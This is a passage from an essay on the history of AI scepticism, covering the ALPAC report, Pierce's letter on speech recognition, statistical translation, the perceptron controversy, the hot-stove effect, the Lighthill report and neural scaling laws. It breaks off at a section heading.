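ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is mostly about whether the government needed machine translation, and the committee decided that it didn't. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Some 500 translators were registered as looking for work, and the federal employment service in Washington had no requests for full-time translators. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. It had spent some $20 million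 over ten years trying to automate the work, though Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate because the larger figure includes computer equipment and other projects.

The machines saved little money, if any. The US Air Force ran a Russian translation system whose output human editors then corrected. It cost slightly less than the Air Force's own staff translators but more than translators outside it:

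| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine with human editors | $36 |
| Outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 |

The comparison isn't exact, since the last price is per thousand English words and the others are per thousand Russian words. The machine's figure also leaves out overheads and equipment costs, whereas the contractors' price includes their overheads, so the machine was probably worse value than it looks. Machine translation was also slow. An average document took 109 days, mostly because of waits for editing and production.

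Machine translations were poor. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. After editing, the gaps were 11 and 13 per cent. ALPAC printed samples from four systems, one of which translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and noted that the Georgetown team's sentences from 1954 had been more readable. Hutchins objects to that comparison because the team had built its program around those sentences, while the later systems were translating an ordinary article on space biology.

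The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect". Like Bar-Hillel's weaker claim, this was a judgement about the near future. The committee thought it very unlikely that machine translation would come suddenly, but said nobody could guarantee that it wouldn't. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but said nobody knew how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge.

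ALPAC recommended funding both computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and improvements to human translation. It wanted funders to support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. The improvements to human translation included ways to measure quality and computer aids such as specialised glossaries. Translators at a German military agency had worked much faster with such glossaries and made a third fewer errors. Before the report came out, a senior official of the National Academy of Sciences worried that readers would take it as a reason to end support for computational linguistics too. Pierce therefore added a statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that research, to be spent at four or five centres.

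Most people remembered only the negative part of the report. Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and interest in machine translation became "almost shameful". In *Science*, Nelson (1967) compared the field's prospects to "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins also warns against exaggerating the report's effect. Several projects had closed before it appeared, Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas carried on into the 1970s.

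ALPAC was right about the machines of 1966 and probably right about the government's needs. But it considered only American officials and scientists who read Russian. Hutchins criticises it for overlooking commerce and industry, where demand for translation was already growing. It also could not have foreseen the web, where millions of people want a rough idea of pages that nobody would pay to have translated. A translation that is "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong", as ALPAC described machine output, can still be useful to them.

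### Pierce's letter on speech

Three years after the ALPAC report, Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in an American acoustics journal. Recognisers at the time could identify about 95 per cent of words if the vocabulary was small and only a few people used the machine. At that rate, if errors are independent, a recogniser would get every word of a ten-word sentence right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). Pierce saw no economically sound use for recognisers with that accuracy.

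Pierce's main argument resembles Bar-Hillel's. According to Furui (2015), a Japanese retrospective also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce thought that listeners hear very little of what people say to them and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English can't make out. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require a machine with about as much intelligence and knowledge of the language as a native speaker.

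The letter also attacked the researchers. Pierce compared many of them to "mad inventors", and wrote that to sell suckers "one uses deceit and offers glamor". He complained that all the money and effort had produced no basic, clear and certain knowledge. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research. Furui says it resumed several years later under Fumitada Itakura, who had come from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

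As with translation, Pierce was right about the near term. He said that general-purpose recognition was not possible for the time being and that special-purpose machines could do very little, and both statements stayed true for years. His description of how people listen was also largely right. The weak step in his argument was to infer what any machine would need from how people recognise speech. A machine may be able to guess the next word well without a native speaker's intelligence, especially if the range of things people might say to it is small. For example, a program that takes spoken chess moves can ignore everything except the thirty or so legal moves.

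### Recognising speech without understanding it

Despite Pierce's scepticism, ARPA, soon renamed DARPA, began a five-year programme in 1971 to build machines that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words and get fewer than one sentence in ten wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met that target in 1976, with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5 per cent. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* names Bruce Lowerre, a doctoral student, as Harpy's main designer.

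Harpy narrowed the possibilities in advance. Its designers combined every sentence its grammar allowed, and every expected pronunciation of each word, into one large network. When somebody spoke, the program followed several paths through the network at once, compared each with the sound, and kept dropping those that matched badly. This avoided Pierce's objection without answering it, because the network could replace a human listener's general knowledge only for a narrow set of sentences about retrieving documents.

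DARPA stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years even though the programme had met its target, so it is hard to attribute the gap to broken promises.

Meanwhile Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which he managed from 1972, had found a more general substitute for understanding. For each sequence of words a speaker might have said, their system estimated two probabilities. One was how likely those words were to produce the recorded sound, which it learned from transcribed recordings. The other was how likely someone was to say those words, which it learned by counting word sequences in large amounts of text. The system multiplied the two and chose the sequence with the highest result.

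Suppose a noisy recording fits "I ate the bees" three times as well as "I ate the peas", but the system's training text makes "I ate the peas" fifty times as likely as "I ate the bees". Together, these make "peas" about 17 times as likely as "bees" (50 divided by 3). The system does this without knowing what peas are or that people rarely eat bees. Pierce's native speaker on the train does something similar, using expectation to fill in what they didn't hear.

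Pierce had therefore identified the right problem but overestimated what solving it would take. In the usual version of Jelinek's joke about firing linguists, his speech recogniser improved each time one left. KubeDojo dates the joke to 1988.

### The common-test method

Jelinek's methods spread after DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the programme manager Charles Wayne with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation. They write that after the bust in AI, nobody in America could have got money for a programme without that emphasis.

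The linguist Mark Liberman, who worked at Bell Labs from the 1970s, traces Wayne's approach to Pierce. In his account, the ALPAC report and the 1969 letter had left officials afraid of paying for glamour and deceit, and Wayne designed a programme that protected them from it. Every team received the same recordings to learn from. A neutral government agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then tested the systems on recordings the teams had not seen and scored them by one fixed measure. Afterwards the teams had to explain their methods to one another.

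This would have made it nearly impossible to pass off a demonstration like the one in 1954 as a general success. Dostert's team chose the sentences, wrote the dictionary to fit them, and invited the press. In a shared test, someone else chooses the material and keeps it secret, so a system that handles only prepared examples does badly. If a method does well, other teams can find out why and copy it, which gives the field the kind of certain knowledge that Pierce had said was missing. ALPAC's list of translation research topics had begun with practical ways to evaluate translation.

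Liberman's account of how the funding returned is persuasive, but the tests were not the only cause of the progress. Jelinek's group developed its main ideas with IBM's money before Wayne's programme existed, and computers became vastly faster in the same years. Fixed scores also have a drawback. Some researchers complained that the tests left out the systems' users and what they wanted to do.

The tests make it possible to date the progress. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In the mid-1990s, good systems still had error rates above 40 per cent on Switchboard, one of the hardest standard tests, which uses telephone conversations between strangers. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, disagreed with colleagues who thought steady improvement would close the gap with human listeners.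 He argued that machines were still far from human performance and that a revolution in thinking was needed.

In 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard. IBM had measured the same rate for professional human transcribers, but Microsoft had earlier measured theirs at 5.9 per cent, so the claim to have matched people depends on which transcribers are used for comparison. Levinson was right that the gap was large, since closing it took another 22 years. It isn't clear whether he was right about the revolution. Neural networks replaced many of the older methods after about 2010 and reduced error rates sharply, but researchers kept their recordings, their tests and the approach of learning from data.

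These systems also showed that Pierce's condition was too strict. In 2017 they could transcribe a telephone call about as accurately as a professional, but they couldn't have answered a simple question about it. Accuracy still depends heavily on the recording. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its Canary-Qwen model had an error rate of about 1.6 per cent on clearly read audiobooks and about 10 per cent on recordings of meetings.

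### Translation from paired texts

In the late 1980s several members of Jelinek's group applied the same method to translation. They treated a French sentence as a garbled recording of an English one, and looked for the English sentence that was likely in itself and likely to have produced the French. In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel had criticized the "overestimation of statistics" in this field.

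To estimate how English words turn into French ones, the group used the Canadian parliament's debates, which are published in both languages. The texts did not mark which words matched, so the program worked that out by repeated guessing. Suppose it has two pairs of phrases, "the house" with *la maison*, and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first it treats each English word as equally likely to match either French word in the paired phrase. After one round, it gives "the" a 50 per cent chance of becoming *la* and a 25 per cent chance of becoming each of the others, because "the" occurs with *la* twice and with *maison* and *fleur* once each.

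"House" still has an even chance of becoming *la* or *maison*. But in the next round, "house" is a better explanation for *maison* than "the" is, by 50 per cent to 25, so the program raises the chance that "house" becomes *maison* from 50 to 57 per cent. Further rounds raise it more. With more than a million pairs of sentences, the same procedure produced a usable dictionary, without a linguist having to write it, that gave a probability for every entry.

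This didn't refute Bar-Hillel's argument, because his standard was the work of a qualified translator and the statistical systems didn't meet it. A system that looks at a few neighbouring words can still choose the wrong meaning of "pen", and these systems made many mistakes of that sort. They were useful anyway, because most sentences can be translated without knowing facts like the size of a toy box, and most readers of web pages could tolerate errors. Bar-Hillel had allowed that sentences requiring such knowledge might be rare in scientific texts.

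It is hard to say how much sooner machine translation would have improved if American funding had continued after 1966. The statistical method needed millions of words of machine-readable paired text and computers able to process it, and researchers in 1966 had neither. So the cut may have delayed progress by less than the twenty-year gap suggests. On the other hand, researchers who have left a field can't notice when the missing resources arrive. IBM's group came to translation from speech recognition, where the company had kept funding research.

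In 2016 Google began to replace its statistical system with a neural network that takes in a whole sentence before translating it. In Google's own tests, in which people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences, the new system made about 60 per cent fewer errors on average. Two years later Microsoft claimed to have matched human translators on Chinese news. Other researchers then found that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they could read whole documents instead of single sentences. This is consistent with Bar-Hillel's view that much of what determines a sentence's meaning lies outside it.

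Large language models have since weakened that objection too. They read whole documents and usually translate sentences like the one about the pen correctly. The famous sentence is a poorer test than new sentences that depend on other everyday facts, because it appears in many texts the models were trained on. The models have learned much of what Bar-Hillel thought a universal encyclopedia would have to contain, without anyone writing one.

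The field's main shared test is the annual evaluation by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In 2025 its organisers chose difficult texts, because systems were doing too well on easy ones, and had people mark the errors. General-purpose language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the strongest systems. Quality still varies a great deal between languages, and hospitals and courts have good reason to have a person check the result. But for languages with plenty of text to learn from, Bar-Hillel's 1962 claim that machine translation will never approach the work of qualified translators is no longer credible. His more cautious 1960 claim, which covered only the foreseeable future, stayed true for about half a century.

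## Neural networks and the cost of learning too much from failure

People who say that critics overreact to AI's failures often cite neural networks. Most American AI researchers had given up on them by 1970, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Two critics of neural networks had considered something close to the method that eventually worked and judged it a dead end, whereas the early critics of machine translation and speech recognition had mostly not examined the methods that finally worked in those fields.

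### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, announced the perceptron, a machine that would learn to recognise shapes from examples. The US Navy's research office paid for the work. On 8 July the New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. The newspaper's headline on 13 July was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

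Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the popular press had shown all the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Rosenblatt (1958) had himself told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

The machine he built, the Mark I, was much more modest. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a grid of 400 light sensors connected to 512 "association units", which were connected to eight output units. Each unit multiplied its incoming signals by numbers called weights, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. When the machine gave a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights leading to the output units. All the other weights stayed fixed, so engineers now call this a single-layer network.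 Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the adjustable weights would do a task, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

### A lamp with two switches

Some tasks have no such setting. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR). Many hallway lamps work this way, with two switches controlling a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up.

A single unit can easily light the lamp when both switches are up. It gives each switch a weight of 1 and uses a threshold of 1.5, so one switch isn't enough and two are. For XOR, call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit has to meet four conditions:

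- with both switches down the total is 0 and the lamp stays off, so *t* is at least 0;
- with only the first switch up the lamp is on, so *a* is more than *t*;
- with only the second switch up the lamp is on, so *b* is more than *t*;
- with both up the lamp is off, so *a* + *b* is no more than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* more than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* is also more than *t*. This violates the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find values that meet all the conditions.

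An extra unit that fires only when both switches are up solves the problem if it sends its signal to the lamp with a weight of −2. If the lamp's threshold is 0.5, one switch up gives a total of 1, which lights the lamp, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which doesn't.

But nobody in the early 1960s had a reliable way to train such a unit. When the lamp is wrong, the trainer knows what the lamp should have done, but not what the unit in the middle should have done. The engineer J. K. Hawkins described both the XOR problem and this difficulty in a 1961 review, so perceptron researchers knew about them long before their best-known critics published a book.

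### Theorems and a guess

That book was *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. They assumed that each association unit is connected to only part of the grid, because a unit connected to all of it could do the whole computation by itself. They then proved that telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even requires at least one unit connected to the entire grid. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires some units to be connected to more and more points as the grid grows, and to many hundreds each on a 100 by 100 grid.

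One of their proofs is like the lamp argument on a larger scale. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end would join them, and so would a change at the right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. If each unit takes input from only a small patch, no unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. To classify the joined figures correctly, the machine needs each change alone to push the total above the threshold. Both together then push it higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

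These theorems are still correct. But Minsky and Papert offered only their "intuitive judgement" that the extension to networks with several trainable layers "is sterile", and they said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. This was a weak defence, since an ordinary computer program can count them. He also objected that Minsky and Papert treated the single-layer machine as the finished product, when it had only ever been a first step. He was right about that, but he could offer only the hope that larger perceptrons would do better.

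### Who had already left

According to the usual story, the book ended research on neural networks. Minsky told a journalist around 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before it and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the story as Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He admitted that he had felt some hostility and had thought research money was being wasted on neural networks. But he said readers had taken the book as proof of much more than it showed.

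Olazaran interviewed the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had stopped neural network research before the book appeared. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group wanted to train networks with more than one layer and "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 Widrow was working on antennas that could tune out interference, which needed only a single trainable unit. At about the same time, the group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute ran out of money and ideas. It hired one of Minsky's former students and built Shakey, the robot whose abilities *Life* magazine later exaggerated.

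Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons in 1969, and he was short of money too. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out. One of Rosenblatt's colleagues at Cornell blamed the shortage on the Mansfield Amendment, which required research funded by the Pentagon's 1970 budget to have a direct military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

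So the book cannot have driven most of these people away, although many of its arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s and probably influenced some of them. Its larger effect may have been to discourage anyone from coming back. According to 37steps, a blog about pattern recognition, people who presented work on multilayer perceptrons had to answer the question "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" for almost 25 years.

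Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that researchers came to read the book as a refutation of all neural networks because the rival approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules was becoming established and needed justification. This plausibly explains how a guess came to be treated as a proof. But his interviews also show that the technical problem was serious. Widrow badly wanted multilayer networks to work and couldn't train them. A funder in 1966 therefore had good reason to spend the money on something else, but not to conclude that nobody would ever solve the problem.

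### From 1986 to ImageNet

A solution became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation. The units in the early networks either fired or didn't, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference to the answer. Rumelhart and his colleagues instead used units whose output rises smoothly. With these units, a program can work backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed, then adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error.

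Other researchers had found ways to train networks with several layers before *Perceptrons* appeared. The course notes *Historical Context and Timeline* list a 1965 method by Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine and a 1967 method by Shun'ichi Amari in Japan.

Minsky and Papert weren't convinced. Papert thought people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new networks, and pointed out that one network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn XOR, which has only four cases. In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome the old limitations. He complained that because people believed it, nobody was working out what networks with many layers couldn't do.

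Neural networks then went out of fashion a second time. Banks used them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, but networks with many layers were slow and hard to train. Many researchers preferred newer methods such as support vector machines, which were easier to analyse mathematically and often did as well on the small data sets of the time.

Opinion changed after the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if the correct one wasn't among them. The 2011 winner had an error rate of about 26 per cent. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton got 15.3 per cent, while the next-best team got 26.2. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4 per cent.

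Krizhevsky's team trained its network by backpropagation. But the network had about 60 million weights and ran on graphics processors developed for video games, whereas the Mark I had at most about 4,000 adjustable weights (512 × 8). As with translation, much of the delay came from a lack of data and computing power, which more confidence in neural networks in 1969 would not have provided.

### The hot-stove effect

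Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the "hot stove effect", a bias that arises when people's past experience determines what they try next. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) explains it with restaurants. Somebody whose first meal is unusually good goes back and discovers that the food is ordinary, but somebody whose first meal is unusually bad stays away and never learns that the food is usually better.

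Suppose 100 laboratories try a new method that works half the time, and each gives up after its first failure. On average, 50 fail at the first attempt and quit. Another 25 quit after one success and one failure, 12 or 13 after two successes and a failure, and so on. If each laboratory estimates the success rate from its own results, the first 50 conclude that the method never works. The average estimate across all 100 is about 31 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

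None of the laboratories has reasoned carelessly about its own results. Those that succeed at first overrate the method, but they keep trying it and their later results correct the mistake, while those that fail at first underrate it and stop, so they get no later results to correct them.

The full record would correct them. Each of the 100 laboratories fails once, and a method that works half the time will also have produced about 100 successes. A newcomer who read all the laboratory notebooks would estimate 50 per cent, while one who averaged the laboratories' opinions would get 31 per cent. Students choosing a subject and officials choosing whom to fund are more likely to hear the opinions.

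Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a version of the effect in opinions that groups form collectively. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that trying an option less often after a disappointment is enough to produce the bias, even if people don't abandon the option completely.

Neural networks fit this explanation only in part. The groups of the 1960s didn't quit after one unlucky attempt, and Widrow had no general rule for training several layers, so better luck would hardly have helped him. The chance of success was very low in 1966 and much higher by 1990. Like the researchers who left machine translation, those who had quit were unlikely to notice the change. Hostile questions at conferences probably made this worse by discouraging the few who would otherwise have tried again.

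The effect also doesn't show that quitting was a bad decision. Widrow's learning rule was very useful outside neural networks, and engineers built it into modems and devices that remove echoes from telephone calls. He probably achieved more this way than he would have by spending another twenty years on multilayer networks.

### Doubts that held up

An abandoned method may also deserve its bad reputation. If the method in the example had never worked, all 100 laboratories would have rightly quit after one attempt. An outsider who saw only that they had quit couldn't tell whether they were right or had stopped too soon. In three cases from the 1980s, the doubters have been right so far.

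Some champions of expert systems thought that intelligence was mostly a matter of knowledge, and that a program with enough rules would eventually become general. But adding a second set of rules gave a program a second speciality without giving it common sense. Haigh, who studied computer science in the early 1990s, recalls in Communications of the ACM that the database techniques he learned were simplified versions of ones that worked on real problems, while the AI techniques, which were based on searching through possibilities, would have collapsed in serious use. Companies still use hand-written rules for many narrow jobs, but nobody has turned them into a general intelligence.

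Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Olazaran gives its planned budget as $850 million. By the time the main project ended in 1992, its researchers had built machines that ran logic programs on hundreds of processors at once, but the machines could not hold a conversation or reason about everyday matters. The government offered the software for free, but companies showed little interest. Today's chatbots do much of what the planners wanted, but they learn from text, which was not the project's method. Sceptics were right about the project, but anyone who concluded that computers would never converse was wrong.

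The third is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at the research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan. His team set out to write down common sense by hand, much the same encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Haigh illustrates the task with a puzzle about a game show that has a car behind one door and goats behind two others. To understand it, a program needs the facts that contestants keep what they find and that most people would rather have a car than a goat. Lenat hoped that within about ten years Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. When he died in 2023, it contained tens of millions of statements but still hadn't reached that point. Haigh thinks it mostly showed the limitations of symbolic AI.

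### Counting the sceptics

| What sceptics doubted | Were they right? |
|---|---|
| That usable machine translation of scientific texts was close (ALPAC, 1966) | Yes, for decades |
| That machines would ever translate as well as qualified people (Bar-Hillel, 1962) | No, at least for languages with plenty of text |
| That a machine without a native speaker's knowledge and intelligence could recognise general speech (Pierce, 1969) | No, as far as transcription goes |
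| That adding trainable layers to perceptrons would lead anywhere (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | No |
| That expert systems would lead to general intelligence | Yes, so far |
| That the Fifth Generation project would reach its technical goals | Yes |
| That Cyc would learn common sense from hand-written facts | Yes, so far |

The sceptics were right in four of the seven cases, but that count depends entirely on which cases are included. Adding the Semantic Web would make it five of eight. Someone who wanted to show that sceptics are usually wrong after a bust could choose only translation, speech and neural networks, where the sceptics were wrong every time. Those three are famous because they recovered, so they aren't evidence of how often abandoned methods recover.

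If funders drop 40 methods and four later succeed, the sceptics are wrong about only one in ten. But most people who read about the history of AI will read about those four, and may conclude that sceptics are nearly always wrong.

The hot-stove effect distorts the count in the other direction. Suppose nobody has retried 20 of the 36 methods that didn't recover. Some of those 20 might work now, so it would be premature to conclude that the sceptics were right about all 36. People did retry 20 other methods, and the sceptics were right about 16 of them, or 80 per cent. That rate may not apply to the methods that were never retried, since people are more likely to go back to a method that looks promising. There is therefore very little support for claiming that post-bust sceptics are usually wrong or that they are usually right.

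How much a method has been tested is probably a better guide to whether its sceptics are right than their use of the word "never". Bar-Hillel in effect said "never" and was wrong, but people who said that expert systems would never lead to general intelligence look right. When Minsky and Papert called multilayer networks sterile, hardly anyone had been able to train one, so their guess had little evidence behind it. Lenat's team worked on Cyc for about four decades, so doubts about that approach are much better founded.

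Other symbolic methods haven't been tried for as long. Since 2012 most of the money and students in AI have gone to neural networks, and if a young researcher proposes building a general intelligence from hand-written rules, people will probably cite Cyc as an objection, much as they used to cite *Perceptrons* against neural networks.

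## Whether the old reasons for caution survived the success of scaling

Neural networks replaced the methods that AI's critics of the 1970s had examined. Those critics had technical reasons for caution as well as a list of missed dates, and a technical reason can go out of date when the technology changes. The best-known statement of their reasons is the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973). Its author, an expert on fluid dynamics, spent two months reading about AI and talking to people who worked in it. He and other critics of the period had five main objections:

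- the number of possibilities a program has to search grows explosively with the size of the problem;
- programs worked only in tiny artificial worlds;
- people had to write in the knowledge by hand;
- computers were too slow;
- nobody could say how much progress more money or effort would bring.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Suppose a robot has to rearrange some blocks and has five possible moves at each step. Each extra move multiplies the number of plans by five, so there are 25 plans of two moves, almost 10 million of ten moves and about 95 trillion of 20 moves. A computer that checks a million plans a second needs ten seconds for the ten-move plans and three years for the 20-move plans. Making it a thousand times faster lets it look only about four moves further ahead in the same time. Mathematicians call this a combinatorial explosion. Lighthill blamed it for many of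 AI's disappointments, and he was right that faster computers wouldn't fix programs that checked every plan.

McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. If a good rule of thumb leaves two sensible moves at each step, there are only about a million 20-move plans, and the computer can check them in a second. But people had to invent such rules for each kind of problem. Lighthill thought the modest success of chess programs mainly reflected the skill of the people who made them.

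A neural network can learn such rules from examples. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its networks had learned to pick out promising moves, so the program could ignore nearly all the others.

Language models mostly write without searching through possible texts. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) choose from 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Instead of comparing these sequences, a model estimates how likely each token is to come next, picks one, and repeats.

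The combinatorial explosion is a fact of arithmetic, so it still limits any program that has to check every possibility. But it is no longer a general reason to think a machine can't handle a wide range of problems.

### Small worlds and hand-written knowledge

Lighthill's best evidence about artificial worlds was a program he admired, which Terry Winograd had written as a doctoral student at MIT to converse in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out sensible commands and asked about ambiguous ones, and some researchers who had lost faith in AI regained it after reading Winograd's thesis. But Lighthill pointed out that a large computer running very sophisticated software could only just manage a slow conversation about a few blocks. A larger world would have more objects, more facts about each one, and many more ways to combine them.

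He was right about that program, since nobody managed to extend its methods to general conversation. Language models aren't confined to one narrow subject, because their training text covers most subjects people write about, so the same model can discuss blocks, tax law and cheese.

Lighthill also noticed that the successful programs were full of human knowledge about one subject. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did well because its designers had studied the chemistry in detail. He called this reliance on human knowledge a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI. McCarthy answered that finding a way to represent knowledge in a computer was a central research problem. He said most researchers thought they had to make more progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge automatically.

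Neural networks reversed that order. They acquire knowledge from text, and the representation develops during training, in a form that nobody fully understands.

People still supply the knowledge, because they wrote the text that models learn from. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard 2025) cites the AI researcher François Chollet for a closer parallel with the 1970s: companies pay large numbers of people to write training examples for the things their models get wrong. Improvement of that kind may be weak evidence of general ability. But hand-written knowledge made up most of DENDRAL, and it is now a small addition to what a model learns for itself.

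### Computing power and measured progress

Lighthill mentioned computers' lack of power only briefly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of DeepMind's language model Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A computer doing a million operations a second, which was fast for an AI laboratory in 1973, would have needed about 18 billion years for the same training.

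So a large language model would have been impossible to build in 1973, and no one had a good reason to think that so much computation would help. With exhaustive search, a thousand times more computation extended the search by only four moves.

McCarthy, who defended AI against Lighthill, complained that much of its research had "look ma, no hands" disease. Somebody would make a computer do something new and write a paper saying so, often without a coherent account of how the program worked. A funder could read a hundred such papers without learning what twice the money would buy. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978, yet he didn't see how anyone could set a date for solving the problem that held them back. (He lost the bet, to the chess master David Levy.)

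In 1972, Lighthill received letters suggesting that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported the opposite view, that it was unrealistic to expect 20th-century general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. That forecast was correct, but he refused to speculate beyond the 20th century.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, measured how a model's results depended on the effort put into it. Their measure of results was the model's *loss*, which is low when the model predicts text well. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of about 2.3, and raising that probability to 1 in 2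 would lower the loss to about 0.7.

They trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they divided the computation sensibly between the size of the model and the length of its training, the loss *L* followed a simple formula, where *C* is the amount of computation and *C*₀ is a constant:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

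Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent (a factor of 10^−0.05, or about 0.89). Halving the loss requires about a million times as much computation (2^20).

Optimists and sceptics can both use this formula. Some of the trends held over more than seven powers of ten, so a company could predict fairly well how much a larger training run would reduce the loss. But the returns diminish severely, as Kaplan and colleagues note. They also expected the trend to level off, because no amount of knowledge makes every word of a text predictable.

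Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, published a formula that includes this limit:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to more than 400 training runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. If a company makes its model larger but trains it on the same amount of text, only the second term shrinks.

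Companies had been roughly following formulas from 2020, which recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind team found that model size and text should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

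The earlier team went wrong partly because they planned every run for the same length of training, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other researchers have since confirmed the roughly equal growth, although the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. The trend held, but the advice drawn from it lasted only two years. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI should expect such surprises even when the measurements are good.

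Neither formula predicts how useful a model will be. A model can reduce its loss by learning spelling, football results or how to write a proof, and the total loss doesn't show which. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on language tasks people care about, and they had no solid theory of why the laws held. They also suggested that small gains could matter more near the limit. If a perfect model would have a loss of 1.7, a drop from 2.0 to 1.9 is only 5 per cent of the total but a third of the possible improvement. The formula doesn't show whether that third includes good judgement or the ability to run a laboratory.

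The scaling laws also leave out much of the recent progress. After training a model on text, companies now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Extrapolating from present systems to AGI therefore requires other measurements.

### Tests that models used to fail

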